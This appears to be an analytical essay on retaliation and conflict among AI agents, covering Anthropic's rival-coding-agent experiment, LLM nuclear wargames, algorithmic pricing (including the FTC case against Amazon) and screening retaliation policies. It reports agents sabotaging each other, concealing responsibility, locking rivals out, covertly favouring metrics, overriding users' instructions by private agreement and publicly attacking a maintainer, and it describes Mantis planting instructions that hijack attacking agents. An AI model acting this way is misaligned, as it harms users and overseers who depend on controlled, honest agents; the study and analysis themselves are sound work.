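In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language (Go, Rust and TypeScript, according to TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*). The program ran on a machine that all three agents could change, and at the start no agent knew about the others. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model. It based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use.

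The three instructions were incompatible, because an agent that put its own version into service displaced another agent's, even if it meant no harm. In every model tested, agents soon took this for deliberate obstruction and began to protect their own work and sabotage the others'. As the conflict went on, the sabotage escalated from replacing each other's versions to disabling each other's programs, hiding who was responsible and locking rivals out of the machine.

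Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a resolution. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, while dozens of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were still unresolved after four hours.

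The 98% figure describes how runs ended, not how peaceful they were. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force before the agents undid this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that greater capability doesn't by itself make agents better at resolving conflicts, since a more capable agent can also lock out its rivals sooner. Each run also used three copies of the same model, so the 98% figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would reach a truce with a different model.

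### Retaliation, pre-emption or rivalry?

The sabotage looks like retaliation because agents responded to interference with more interference. But only one language could win, so each agent also had a reason to stop rivals that had not interfered with it. An agent might also have attacked first because it expected to be attacked.

One Mythos Preview agent considered shutting the other two agents out. It called the idea "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless conflict that would leave the program unusable. An agent that reasons this way is trying to end the conflict by winning it, and gives little weight to whether the others deserve punishment.

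Anthropic's results can't separate the three motives, but a variant of the forced-deviation test that replaces two of the agents with scripts could. If the remaining agent locked out a script that had never touched the program, the motive would be pre-emption or rivalry. If it attacked only after a script had replaced its version, and stopped when the script stopped, the motive would be closer to retaliation. Giving the agent and the scripts the same target language would remove the rivalry and make any remaining response to interference easier to interpret.

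Whatever the motive, the experiment provides little evidence about deterrence. Anthropic describes no agent that warned others how it would respond to interference, and at first the agents did not know there was anyone to warn. Some also hid their sabotage or made it look like another agent's. A victim that can't tell who harmed it, or why, can't learn which of its own acts to avoid. The runs show that unannounced responses can escalate quickly between agents that misread each other, but this doesn't mean a clear warning would have failed.

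The agents' permissions also mattered. Seemant Sehgal, who heads the security firm BreachLock, told TechRadar that conflict is foreseeable when autonomous systems have "competing objectives and the means to act". Security researcher Jeremiah Fowler recommended giving agents only the permissions their task requires. This could prevent an agent from locking out other agents, but it could still overwrite their work if its own task required changing the same program.

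### Early wargames between model-run states

Wargames give models explicit opponents, a history of hostile acts and a chance to make threats. An influential early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Eight agents, all running on the same model, each led a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. Every day they could message each other and chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five long-outdated models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting situations (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack), for 150 simulations in all.

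All five models escalated at the start. Average escalation was higher at the end than at the beginning for every combination of model and situation, but most of the increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 changed most, with its escalation score in the neutral situation rising from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear attacks were rare except with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, where they made up about 7% of actions.

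Whether a nation counts as escalating here depends on how its actions are scored. A peaceful act such as opening negotiations scored −2, military posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear attack 60. A nation that paired every military exercise with an offer of talks would still get a positive score. GPT-4 averaged 9.78 in the neutral situation without any violent action. "Escalation in all models" accurately summarizes the scores, but it covers everything from posturing to nuclear war.

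Some of the violence was pre-emptive. In one run GPT-3.5, playing the nation Red, launched a full nuclear attack on Purple, which had not attacked it, because Purple had acquired nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues also found that military capacity rose in every model and situation, and they suspect that the agents equated more weapons with more security. Such a build-up can start a conflict even if every nation means only to deter, because its neighbours can't tell that the weapons are meant for deterrence.

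Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that users can control much of this escalation. They reran the neutral situation with a small open model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each setting. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Making its word choice less random cut the score by 48%. Nuclear attacks disappeared under the de-escalation prompt, although some escalation remained.

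The study covers one model and doesn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A nation that never retaliated would therefore get an excellent score, even though it would do nothing to deter its neighbours from attacking.

### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Many newer models have since played such games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had a deadline between turns 12 and 20.

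On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's cities. Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000 for scoring, but showed the models only descriptions of the actions.

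The next table shows how often the opponent de-escalated on the turn after a threat or a nuclear move.

| What one side did | Cases | Opponent de-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Made an explicit conditional threat ("if you do X, I will do Y") | 285 | 27% |
| Took any nuclear-level action, including signalling | 268 | 25% |
| Took an action at level 450 or above, where nuclear use begins | 28 | 14% |

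Payne's text gives 18% for the last row, but his detailed count has 4 cases out of 28, or 14%, a difference of one case.

Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the counts for conditional threats don't establish this. After 73% of those threats, the opponent either escalated or stayed at the same level, and Payne doesn't separate the two. Staying at the same level may even be compliance. If A warns that it will answer a nuclear strike in kind, and B continues its conventional offensive without using nuclear weapons, the threat may have worked, but it would still count among the 73%.

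A fair test would check whether the opponent did the specific thing the threat was meant to prevent, and compare the results with turns on which nobody made a threat. If opponents also de-escalate after a quarter of those turns, the threats changed nothing. If they almost never do, a rate of 27% would be a modest success.

GPT-5.2 issued 241 of the 285 threats, Claude Sonnet 4 issued 34, and Gemini issued 10. GPT-5.2 often failed to act on its threats, and some were too vague to test, such as a promise to respond with "appropriate measures". Claude followed through more often, but opponents de-escalated after 29% of its threats, hardly more than the 27% for GPT-5.2. Opponents wrote that they found GPT-5.2's threats hollow, but this made little difference to what they did on the next turn.

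Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, and the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But GPT-5.2 also rated its own copy as highly credible, and that game ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Gemini rated its copy as untrustworthy and reached the nuclear level on the first turn. With only one such game per model, differences between the models could explain the pattern at least as well as credibility does.

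GPT-5.2 behaved differently when the game had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four games against other models, and its actions averaged 78 on Payne's scale. With one, it won six of eight and averaged 200. On the last turn of a 15-turn contest over minerals, it used a nuclear weapon, reasoning that "there is no future turn to recover." This resembles the last-round problem in repeated games. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully isolate the effect of the deadline, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes. In two of them, the model's nation or government might not survive.

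Accidents made the crises worse. When a side took a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had acted knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponents, but no model did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. Both times GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war, it had chosen a less severe action that an accident then escalated. Under a policy of retaliating whenever the other side escalates, a model would have retaliated after every one of these accidents.

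### Games in which nobody can retaliate

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, reduced the crisis to two choices, attacking or doing nothing. The outcomes rank as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking as defection, but any attack ends the game at once, so the victim can never retaliate. The attacker loses only the peaceful periods that might have followed. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games against copies of themselves in each of four conditions.

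| Condition | Games that ended in war, out of 80 | Wars that began in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 52 (65%) | 51 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 65 (81%) | 59 |
| Two agents, known length of ten periods | 80 (100%) | 60 |
| Two agents, unknown length, public messages | 34 (42.5%) | 33 |

A war in the first period can't be revenge, because no one has attacked yet. Some agents gave a pre-emptive reason, that attacking first would at least spare them the worst outcome. The third row matches what theory predicts for games with a known end. Claude Sonnet never attacked in the basic version, but all 20 of its games ended in war when it knew the number of periods. Several agents explicitly reasoned backwards from period ten.

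Agents fought fewer wars when they could exchange messages. Chupilkin credits the messages with building trust, and they do contain pledges and proposed rules, such as one GPT-5 agent's suggestion that anyone who wanted to attack should announce it a period in advance. But the content of the messages can't explain the difference, because agents couldn't read any until the second period, and the difference arose in the first, which had 51 wars without messages and 33 with them. Each condition had just one more war after that. Knowing that they would be able to communicate, or reading a prompt that mentioned it, apparently made agents more willing to hold back at the start.

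*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over Greenland. The agents cooperated 87% of the time in the English-language baseline. When an agent adopted a military posture in the first round, escalation tended to rise in later rounds. The paper attributes this to a loss of confidence that others would enforce the rules. However, early military postures may be more common in games that were already more hostile, so a better test would force one agent to adopt the posture in otherwise identical games.

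### How far to trust the wargames

A model told to lead a nuclear power may write what such a leader would do in a thriller, so its choices may be poor evidence of how it would act with real weapons or servers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) offers some support for this objection. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. All nine models then took part, and five launched in most runs under every condition, against an opponent that could not retaliate.

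Small changes in the prompt also had large effects. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the rate to 93%. With an English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. These differences suggest that the model wasn't following a fixed retaliation policy, since such a policy shouldn't depend on the language the model reasons in.

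But a dramatic story doesn't always make models more aggressive. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) removed the story from a bluffing game, leaving only the rules. GPT-4o-mini's rate of bluffing rose from 8% to between 65% and 67%, while Claude Haiku's stayed just under 60%. The study used only ten games per condition, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

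Rivera and colleagues reduced the role-play problem by telling the agents that their actions had real consequences and never mentioning a simulation, although a model might still guess that it was in one. They also argue that operators would give a real military system a role, goals and a history, much as the researchers did with their agents. The coding experiment is the strongest reply to the role-play objection because its agents sabotaged one another during an ordinary programming task, without being asked to play a hostile character. They may still have suspected a test, which complicates any evaluation of recent models.

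The prompts in Payne's study are a more serious problem. In one scenario, the models read that backing down would look like weakness and drive away allies. In another, both sides read that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". A model that strikes first under that instruction is following the scenario and isn't necessarily misjudging how its opponent will respond to a threat.

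Payne has three answers. The first is that a historical setting lets models draw on relevant knowledge. The second is that each model played both sides and kept its own style on both. The third is that the models behaved very differently under the same prompts, so the prompts can't have determined the outcome. The last two answers show that the models differ, but not that the prompts left the overall level of violence unchanged, because the same pressure could have made all of them more violent. A set of games with neutral wording would help to settle this. In one first-strike game, Claude did resist the alarm at first, arguing that the intelligence might be wrong.

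The scoring also favored escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap in severity, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that conceded while the other escalated therefore lost territory, and matching the other side's move stopped the loss. Severe actions also wore down both sides' forces, but only a simultaneous all-out attack by both counted as mutual destruction. A model that answers one nuclear threat with another may simply be playing to win under these rules.

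Payne's categories also inflate nuclear use. He reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, counting every action at 450 or above, but the actions at 850 and 950 are threats against cities. He notes that on three occasions a side made such a threat before anyone had used nuclear weapons, so the share of games with a strike could be below 95%.

GPT-5.2 escalated at very different rates depending on the study's design. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), it rarely chose or threatened nuclear force, and nuclear use made up less than 2% of every model's answers in crisis scenarios. In Payne's games, it reached level 450 in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. In Touchent's board game, it launched in 93–100% of runs. These rates aren't directly comparable, since a long game offers many chances to use a weapon, and none of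 them alone measures the model's general tendency to escalate.

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models for one recommendation at a time and repeated each of 9,514 questions five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They averaged 31% when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect the countries' actual doctrines.

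All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An opponent can't predict what such a model will do from one previous response, so the model's threats are hard to rely on. But the benchmark has no opponent that reacts, so it measures how readily models recommend threats, not whether the threats work.

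Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios. Payne acknowledges that such simulations need calibrating against human reasoning. Jensen and colleagues explain that a fair comparison would need a large and varied group of experts, because experts disagree so much. They cite a 2024 wargame by Lamparth and others about a US-China crisis, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. That game had no nuclear options and used much older models. Payne suggests that models may escalate further than people before reaching a line they won't cross, but adds that there are few historical crises to compare them with, and none between great powers in which anyone used a nuclear weapon.

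### How some conflicts ended in agreement

The coding agents that reached a truce had usually recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these runs, they apologised in notes left with the code, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. Removing the sabotage probably helped more than the apology, because the other agents could check it and because it meant giving up an advantage. Asking a human made sense because the dispute came from three conflicting instructions, and none of the agents had the authority to choose among them.

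Anthropic suspects that truces depend on whether a model considers how the others see the situation and will react. It says Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they did not do this. One could test this directly by telling all three agents about each other's instructions at the start. If the older models then stopped fighting, the main cause was misunderstanding; otherwise, it was their rivalry.

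In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter by a contest that the best-performing language version would win. If each of the three agents is equally likely to win a fight, a fair contest gives each the same one-in-three chance without the damage. All three should then prefer the contest, as long as the losers accept the result. The Rust agent tried to improve its odds by looking for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, while taking care "not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents conceded, abandoning what their users had asked for under rules the agents had negotiated among themselves.

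Payne's games left much less room for agreement. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which happened 45 times. In the first-strike game where it doubted the intelligence, Claude opened with that move and Gemini de-escalated in response, but Claude then gradually increased the pressure until it won. The leaders had no outside authority to appeal to, and one side won under the rules even if both stopped fighting, so a truce would still have left one leader with the defeat its prompt had told it to avoid.

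## Observation: retaliation by deployed systems

Pricing software is the best-documented case of retaliation outside experiments, because shops publish their prices and competition authorities can demand a company's internal documents. Suppose two online shops, A and B, sell the same kettle for $20 and each pays $12 for it. They split 100 buyers a day, so each earns $400 a day. If B cuts its price to $19, it gets all the buyers and earns $700 a day until A matches the cut. They then split the buyers again, and B earns $350 a day.

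A one-day sale is therefore profitable for B only if A takes more than about 3.4 hours to match it. If A's program matches the sale within five minutes, B gains about $1 in those minutes and loses about $50 over the rest of the day.

A's program is close to tit-for-tat, with a price cut as the defection. But a shop that only wanted to keep its customers would also match the cut, so matching alone doesn't show that A is trying to deter anyone. If deterrence works here, only the shops benefit, because neither cuts its price and their customers pay more.

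### The case against Amazon

In September 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon. The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company uses two automated rules to discourage discounts.

If Amazon finds an independent seller's product for less on another site, it removes the seller's offer from the Buy Box, the part of the page with the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons. Nearly 98% of Amazon's sales allegedly go through that box. Daily Maverick (2023) describes a seller who lost his place in it over a five-cent difference. Amazon told him he could restore it by lowering his price on Amazon, and he did. In other cases he raises his price on the competing site or lets his stock sell out.

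The notice is consistent with Amazon's claim that the rule gets customers a lower price. The FTC argues that, because Amazon's fees are high, the rule makes Amazon's price the minimum across the internet. Suppose, hypothetically, that a seller needs $12 from each sale after fees, and that Amazon takes 40% of the price while another site takes 10%. The seller could charge $20 on Amazon and $13.33 on the other site. Matching the lower price on Amazon would leave it only $8, so it charges $20 on both. The FTC alleges that many sellers pay Amazon close to half of their revenue, including advertising and other services.

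Amazon puts selected sellers under a contract with a harsher penalty. Their prices elsewhere must be at least as high as on Amazon 95% of the time, or they could lose the right to sell anything on the marketplace, not just the discounted product. The FTC alleges that fear of such penalties often makes them unnecessary. Some sellers stopped selling on other sites, and one rival marketplace built software to help sellers avoid accidentally undercutting their own Amazon prices.

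The other rule sets the prices of goods that Amazon sells itself. According to the complaint, Jeff Wilke, who used to run Amazon's consumer business, called it a "game theory approach" in which Amazon would "never move first" in lowering prices. The program copies a rival's price cuts and increases to the penny, and Wilke predicted that "prices will go up". Copying the increases is more suspicious than copying the cuts, because a shop competing for customers might stay cheaper for a while after a rival raises its price. Amazon's program allegedly never checks whether that would earn more.

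Amazon answers that, like any shop, it matches other retailers' low prices and declines to promote bad deals, and that the FTC "has it backwards". It also argued in court that matching a rival's price is lawful as long as the price stays above cost. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024) rejected that defence, because the FTC's complaint is that Amazon deterred other firms' discounts, not that its own prices were too low. The federal claims could therefore proceed, but the judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so the ruling is not evidence for them.

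The case has not reached trial. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that the two sides filed their latest pretrial answers on November 25, 2026, with replies due on December 23, and that the plaintiffs put the cost to American consumers at more than $11 billion a year. A judge will hear the case without a jury from March 29, 2027, though the trial may be postponed. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC disagree about whether to postpone it, after the judge in California's separate case against Amazon called a January start for that trial unrealistic.

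### How a fast seller can coerce a slow one

Amazon can react to a price change faster than many of its rivals can. Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, used hourly data from five large online retailers and found that each changed its prices at a regular interval. The slowest did so once a week and the fastest several times an hour, apparently by automated rules that respond to rivals' prices. Using a model fitted to the prices of allergy medicines, they estimated that these differences in technology, even without collusion, raised average prices by about 5% compared with a market in which all five retailers set prices simultaneously.

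Brown and MacKay's later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), shows that a fast program can threaten to retaliate before the current round is over, which can deter even a rival that cares only about that round.

A simple version uses the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose B can change its move once a day, while A's program can respond at any time. If B defects, it earns at a rate of 5 until A responds and 1 for the rest of the day. If A responds within half a day, B averages no more than the 3 it would earn by cooperating, so it has no reason to defect, even if it ignores later days.

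Besides speed, A needs a rule that it rarely changes, so that B can count on being rewarded for cooperating as well as punished for defecting. Without such a rule, A could defect and collect 5 once B has cooperated for the day and is unable to react. B would expect this and defect first. Brown and MacKay note that vendors of pricing software advertise that their rules need little changing, telling firms they can "set it and forget it".

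With both speed and commitment, A can demand more than an equal share. Suppose its program responds instantly to a defection, but also defects for two thirds of each day when B cooperates. B averages 1, the same as it would get by defecting, and A averages 4.33. This resembles the extortion that Press and Dyson discovered, but it works even if B considers only today's payoff.

In Brown and MacKay's pricing model, the fast firm can earn more than its share of what the two firms would make by colluding, and buyers can end up worse off than under a cartel. A cartel would stop raising the slow firm's price once further increases reduced the firms' combined profit. The fast firm considers only its own profit and gains some of the customers the slow firm loses, so it can benefit from pushing that price higher.

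B doesn't have to know that A's program exists. In one version of the model, B sees only its own prices and profits and keeps moving its price in whichever direction raises profit. Whenever B tries a lower price, A quickly lowers its own, so B sells little more and behaves as if its customers hardly cared about price. In simulations with a learning rival, Brown and MacKay found that prices quickly reached the coercive level.

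These results come from a model that assumes away much of what happens in real markets. But the paper also cites a natural experiment in which a legal settlement left a petrol retailer unable to quickly observe and respond to rivals' prices. Byrne and colleagues studied the case and found that differences in pricing speed raise prices.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database, but not what software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2024) therefore inferred which stations had adopted pricing software after it became widely available in 2017. They looked for sudden, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted at about the same time.

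Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from adoption across the rest of its brand, since head-office decisions depend less on local conditions.

Stations with no competitor nearby gained nothing from adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if only one adopted it and rose if both did (by 28% in the study's 2020 version). If the software had helped mainly by predicting demand, stations without competitors should have gained as well.

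Retaliation explains this better. When only A has the software, it can answer B's price cuts quickly, but B still answers A's slowly, so A gains by cutting. Once both respond quickly, neither gains by cutting. In the 2020 version, margins also began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. We would expect this delay if the programs had to learn not to undercut each other, as the laboratory pricing agents did.

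This result is hard to reconcile with Brown and MacKay's model, in which one fast firm is enough to raise prices. Perhaps stations without software still changed their prices often enough to limit their rivals' advantage in speed, or the lone adopters' programs weren't set up to reward high prices. The data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, because nobody outside the firms saw the programs. The researchers may also have misclassified some stations, since a manager who started checking a rival's prices more often could produce the same shifts as software.

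### Retaliation or interaction?

Automated rules can produce what looks like a fight even when nobody is trying to punish or deter anyone, as happened on Amazon in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen found a book about flies on sale there for more than $23 million. One seller's program was apparently setting its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, so each full round raised both prices by about 27%.

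Amazon offers a similar explanation for Project Nessie, an algorithm that the FTC challenges separately. The FTC alleges that Nessie predicted which rivals would follow a price increase, raised Amazon's prices accordingly and brought in more than $1 billion. A company spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2023) that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices so low that they became "unsustainable". Nessie itself was not a form of retaliation under either account.

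The dispute with Zulily, a smaller online shop, is harder to classify. In late 2019 Zulily began showing its own prices next to Amazon's higher ones. According to the FTC, Amazon then removed nearly 2,000 of one supplier's products from the Buy Box and matched Zulily's prices. Zulily cut further, Amazon matched again, and prices kept falling until Zulily dropped the products. After a few months Zulily gave up the price-comparison campaign.

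The price spiral proves little about intent, because a shop that tries to be cheapest and a shop that matches the cheapest price will keep pushing prices down even if neither wants to hurt the other. The evidence of intent is that Amazon allegedly assigned staff to monitor Zulily, whose US sales, about a hundredth of Amazon's, would normally be too small to attract this treatment. When visits to Zulily's site fell, Amazon's head of pricing allegedly told his team to "keep going".

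Wikipedia's bots, automated editors that do routine work such as repairing links, provide a clearer case of mere interaction. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, counted how often bots undid each other's edits. Over ten years, bots on the English-language edition undid other bots' edits an average of 105 times each, compared with 3 times each for human editors undoing other humans' edits.

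Geiger and Halfaker replied in the same year that most of these reversals were not conflicts. Suppose editors rename a page, and a bot updates the links to it. If the editors later restore the old name, another bot will update the links again. The second edit undoes the first, but both bots worked correctly. Even two bots with incompatible rules would not necessarily be retaliating. A bot that restores a particular wording after any change does so regardless of who made the change, and it does nothing to the other bot beyond undoing its work. Retaliation would be a much better description if it then began undoing that bot's edits on unrelated pages.

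### Defences that strike back

Some security systems are designed to harm an attacker, not just keep it out. In March 2025 the internet company Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, which website owners can switch on against crawlers that collect pages without permission. It leads a crawler into a maze of generated pages that waste its time and computing power, leaving it worse off than if it had stayed away.

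It is less clear whether the maze deters anyone. Cloudflare designed it to be hard for a crawler to recognise, since an operator who notices a block can change tactics. But an operator who doesn't notice that its crawler is wasting resources has no reason to stop. Cloudflare's public announcement may discourage some operators in advance, although they can't easily tell which sites have the feature switched on.

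*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a research system called Mantis. When Mantis detects an attack by a language model agent, it plants text that the agent is likely to treat as an instruction. The text can keep the agent busy with useless work or turn it against the computer it runs on. Mantis succeeded in more than 95% of the researchers' experiments, but these did not test whether it would deter real attackers.

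Such a counterattack depends heavily on identifying the attacker correctly. Attackers often work through other people's computers, so striking back may damage another victim's machine. A defender that only wastes the agent's time risks much less harm if it is wrong.

Little public evidence exists about conflicts between deployed language model agents. Anthropic based its experiment with three rival coding agents on behaviour it had seen in deployment, so such conflicts happen, but the detailed figures come from the experiment.

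One documented incident had a human target. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him. The post looks like retaliation because it came after the rejection and could have hurt his reputation. But the agent had given no warning that could have influenced his decision, and we can't tell from a single episode whether it was following a rule.

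### Inferring a threat from field data

Outsiders can rarely read the policy that a deployed system follows. Much of what the public knows about Amazon's rules comes from internal documents that the FTC obtained, and many passages in the published complaint are still redacted. Without such documents, researchers have to infer the rules from behaviour, but several different rules can produce the same prices.

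Even a full log of Amazon's penalties would be hard to interpret, because sellers deterred by the threat are never penalized. A long log might mean that the rule is harsh or that it isn't working. Researchers would need to know how many discounts sellers would have offered without the rule.

In 2017 Walmart offered discounts to online shoppers who collected their orders from its stores, and Amazon's program copied the lower prices. According to the complaint, Amazon staff later estimated that Walmart had discounted hundreds of thousands fewer products than it first planned, and an internal document described the copying as a "financial disincentive for Walmart". This evidence is unusually direct, although the staff may have been inclined to credit their own program for Walmart's change of plan.

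Amazon takes a very different position in California's case, according to MLex's *Amazon moves for judgment against California's competition claims* (2026). It argues that rivals such as Walmart, Target and Costco make their own economic decisions, so nobody can trace their prices to Amazon's conduct. This doesn't rule out deterrence, since a deterred firm also makes its own decision. But Amazon is right that a rival could have abandoned its discounts for other reasons, such as the cost of running them.

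Common shocks cause a similar problem. If wholesale petrol becomes cheaper at 9.00, station A may cut its price at 9.05 and station B at 9.10. B appears to be punishing A, though both are responding to the same fall in costs. Comparing B with stations that buy from the same wholesaler but don't compete with A would help to distinguish retaliation from a response to costs.

Switching a policy on and off can also help, but only if the timing is unrelated to prices. Amazon allegedly turned Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. These changes coincided with heavy customer traffic and media attention, when prices may well differ regardless of Nessie.

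Changes in the law can provide a better comparison. Before 2015, booking sites could require European hotels not to charge less on their own websites, a rule much like the one Amazon allegedly imposes on its sellers. *The real antitrust case against Amazon* (Singh, 2026) cites research that compared countries with and without a ban on these clauses and estimated that a complete ban lowered prices by up to 4%. Countries may still differ in other ways, but a shock that affects them all equally won't distort the result.

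A seller could also run a forced-deviation test in a real market by cutting its prices on randomly chosen products and recording how rivals respond. Because the choice is random, a common shock would affect the discounted and undiscounted products alike. The seller would learn whether rivals respond to a cut and how much their response costs it. It wouldn't learn whether they intended to deter it, or how many other sellers had already decided against cutting prices.

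## Screening a retaliation policy before deployment

Suppose a firm is choosing between two policies for an agent that will play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both policies keep a running total of each player's points and cooperate until the opponent gets ahead. Policy A then defects until the totals are level, while Policy B defects until it is ahead. In the 2025 study by Willis and colleagues, strategies written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet often compared the two running totals, though GPT-4o's did not.

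Two players with the same policy cooperate forever if neither errs. The table shows what happens if the first player defects by mistake in round 1. C means cooperate, D means defect, and the first player's move and total are listed first.

| Round | Policy A: moves | Policy A: totals | Policy B: moves | Policy B: totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (error) | D, C | 5–0 | D, C | 5–0 |
| 2 | C, D | 5–5 | C, D | 5–5 |
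| 3 | C, C | 8–8 | C, D | 5–10 |
| 4 | C, C | 11–11 | D, C | 10–10 |
| 5 | C, C | 14–14 | D, C | 15–10 |
| 6 | C, C | 17–17 | C, D | 15–15 |
| 7 | C, C | 20–20 | C, D | 15–20 |

Under policy A, the players cooperate again in round 3, and the mistake leaves each of them one point worse off. Under policy B, the second player is only level on points after round 2, so it defects again. That puts the first player behind, so it retaliates in turn. This cycle repeats forever, and each player averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

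### Reading the code

The easiest test is to read the policy. In code, A and B may differ by a single character, because A stops retaliating when its total is "greater than or equal to" the opponent's and B when it is "greater than". A reviewer with a checklist could easily pass both, since each has a clear trigger, a single target and a condition for stopping. It helps to check whether that condition works when both players use the same policy. Policy A lets both players stop when their totals are equal, but under policy B a player stops only after pushing the other behind, which triggers the other's retaliation.

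Reviewers who read a policy are good at finding penalties without a limit and conditions that the opponent can never meet, but much worse at predicting how the policy will interact with others they haven't seen. Reading also takes time. For their 2026 study, Willis and colleagues had models write 9,216 strategies, which would take one person 768 hours to read at five minutes each. Their automatic check tested only whether each program ran without errors on some sample histories, and policy B would pass it.

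### Fingerprinting

A computer can try far more situations than a reviewer can imagine. The 2026 study introduced behavioural fingerprinting, which records how a strategy responds to every possible history of its opponents' moves in a short game. The researchers used four players and seven rounds. Each player sees only how many of its three opponents cooperated, so every past round has four possibilities. There is one empty history before round 1, there are four histories before round 2, and there are 4,096 before round 7. Altogether that makes

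1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,461.

Some strategies randomise, so the researchers ran each history 30 times and recorded how often the strategy cooperated next. A strategy's fingerprint is the resulting list of 5,461 numbers between 0 and 1.

The study fingerprinted 512 strategies for each combination of model, game and instruction. The table gives the average cooperation rate, first for strategies the model wrote under a collective instruction and then for those it wrote under a selfish one.

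| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

The instruction to be collective or selfish changed every model's strategies, but Gemini's two groups of strategies were the least separated. Willis and colleagues measured separation by dividing the distance between the average collective fingerprint and the average selfish one by a typical strategy's distance from its own group's average. In the public goods game, this ratio was 2.0 for Claude, 1.8 for GPT and 0.9 for Gemini. A user who tells Gemini to be collective can therefore be less sure of getting a strategy that differs from a selfish one.

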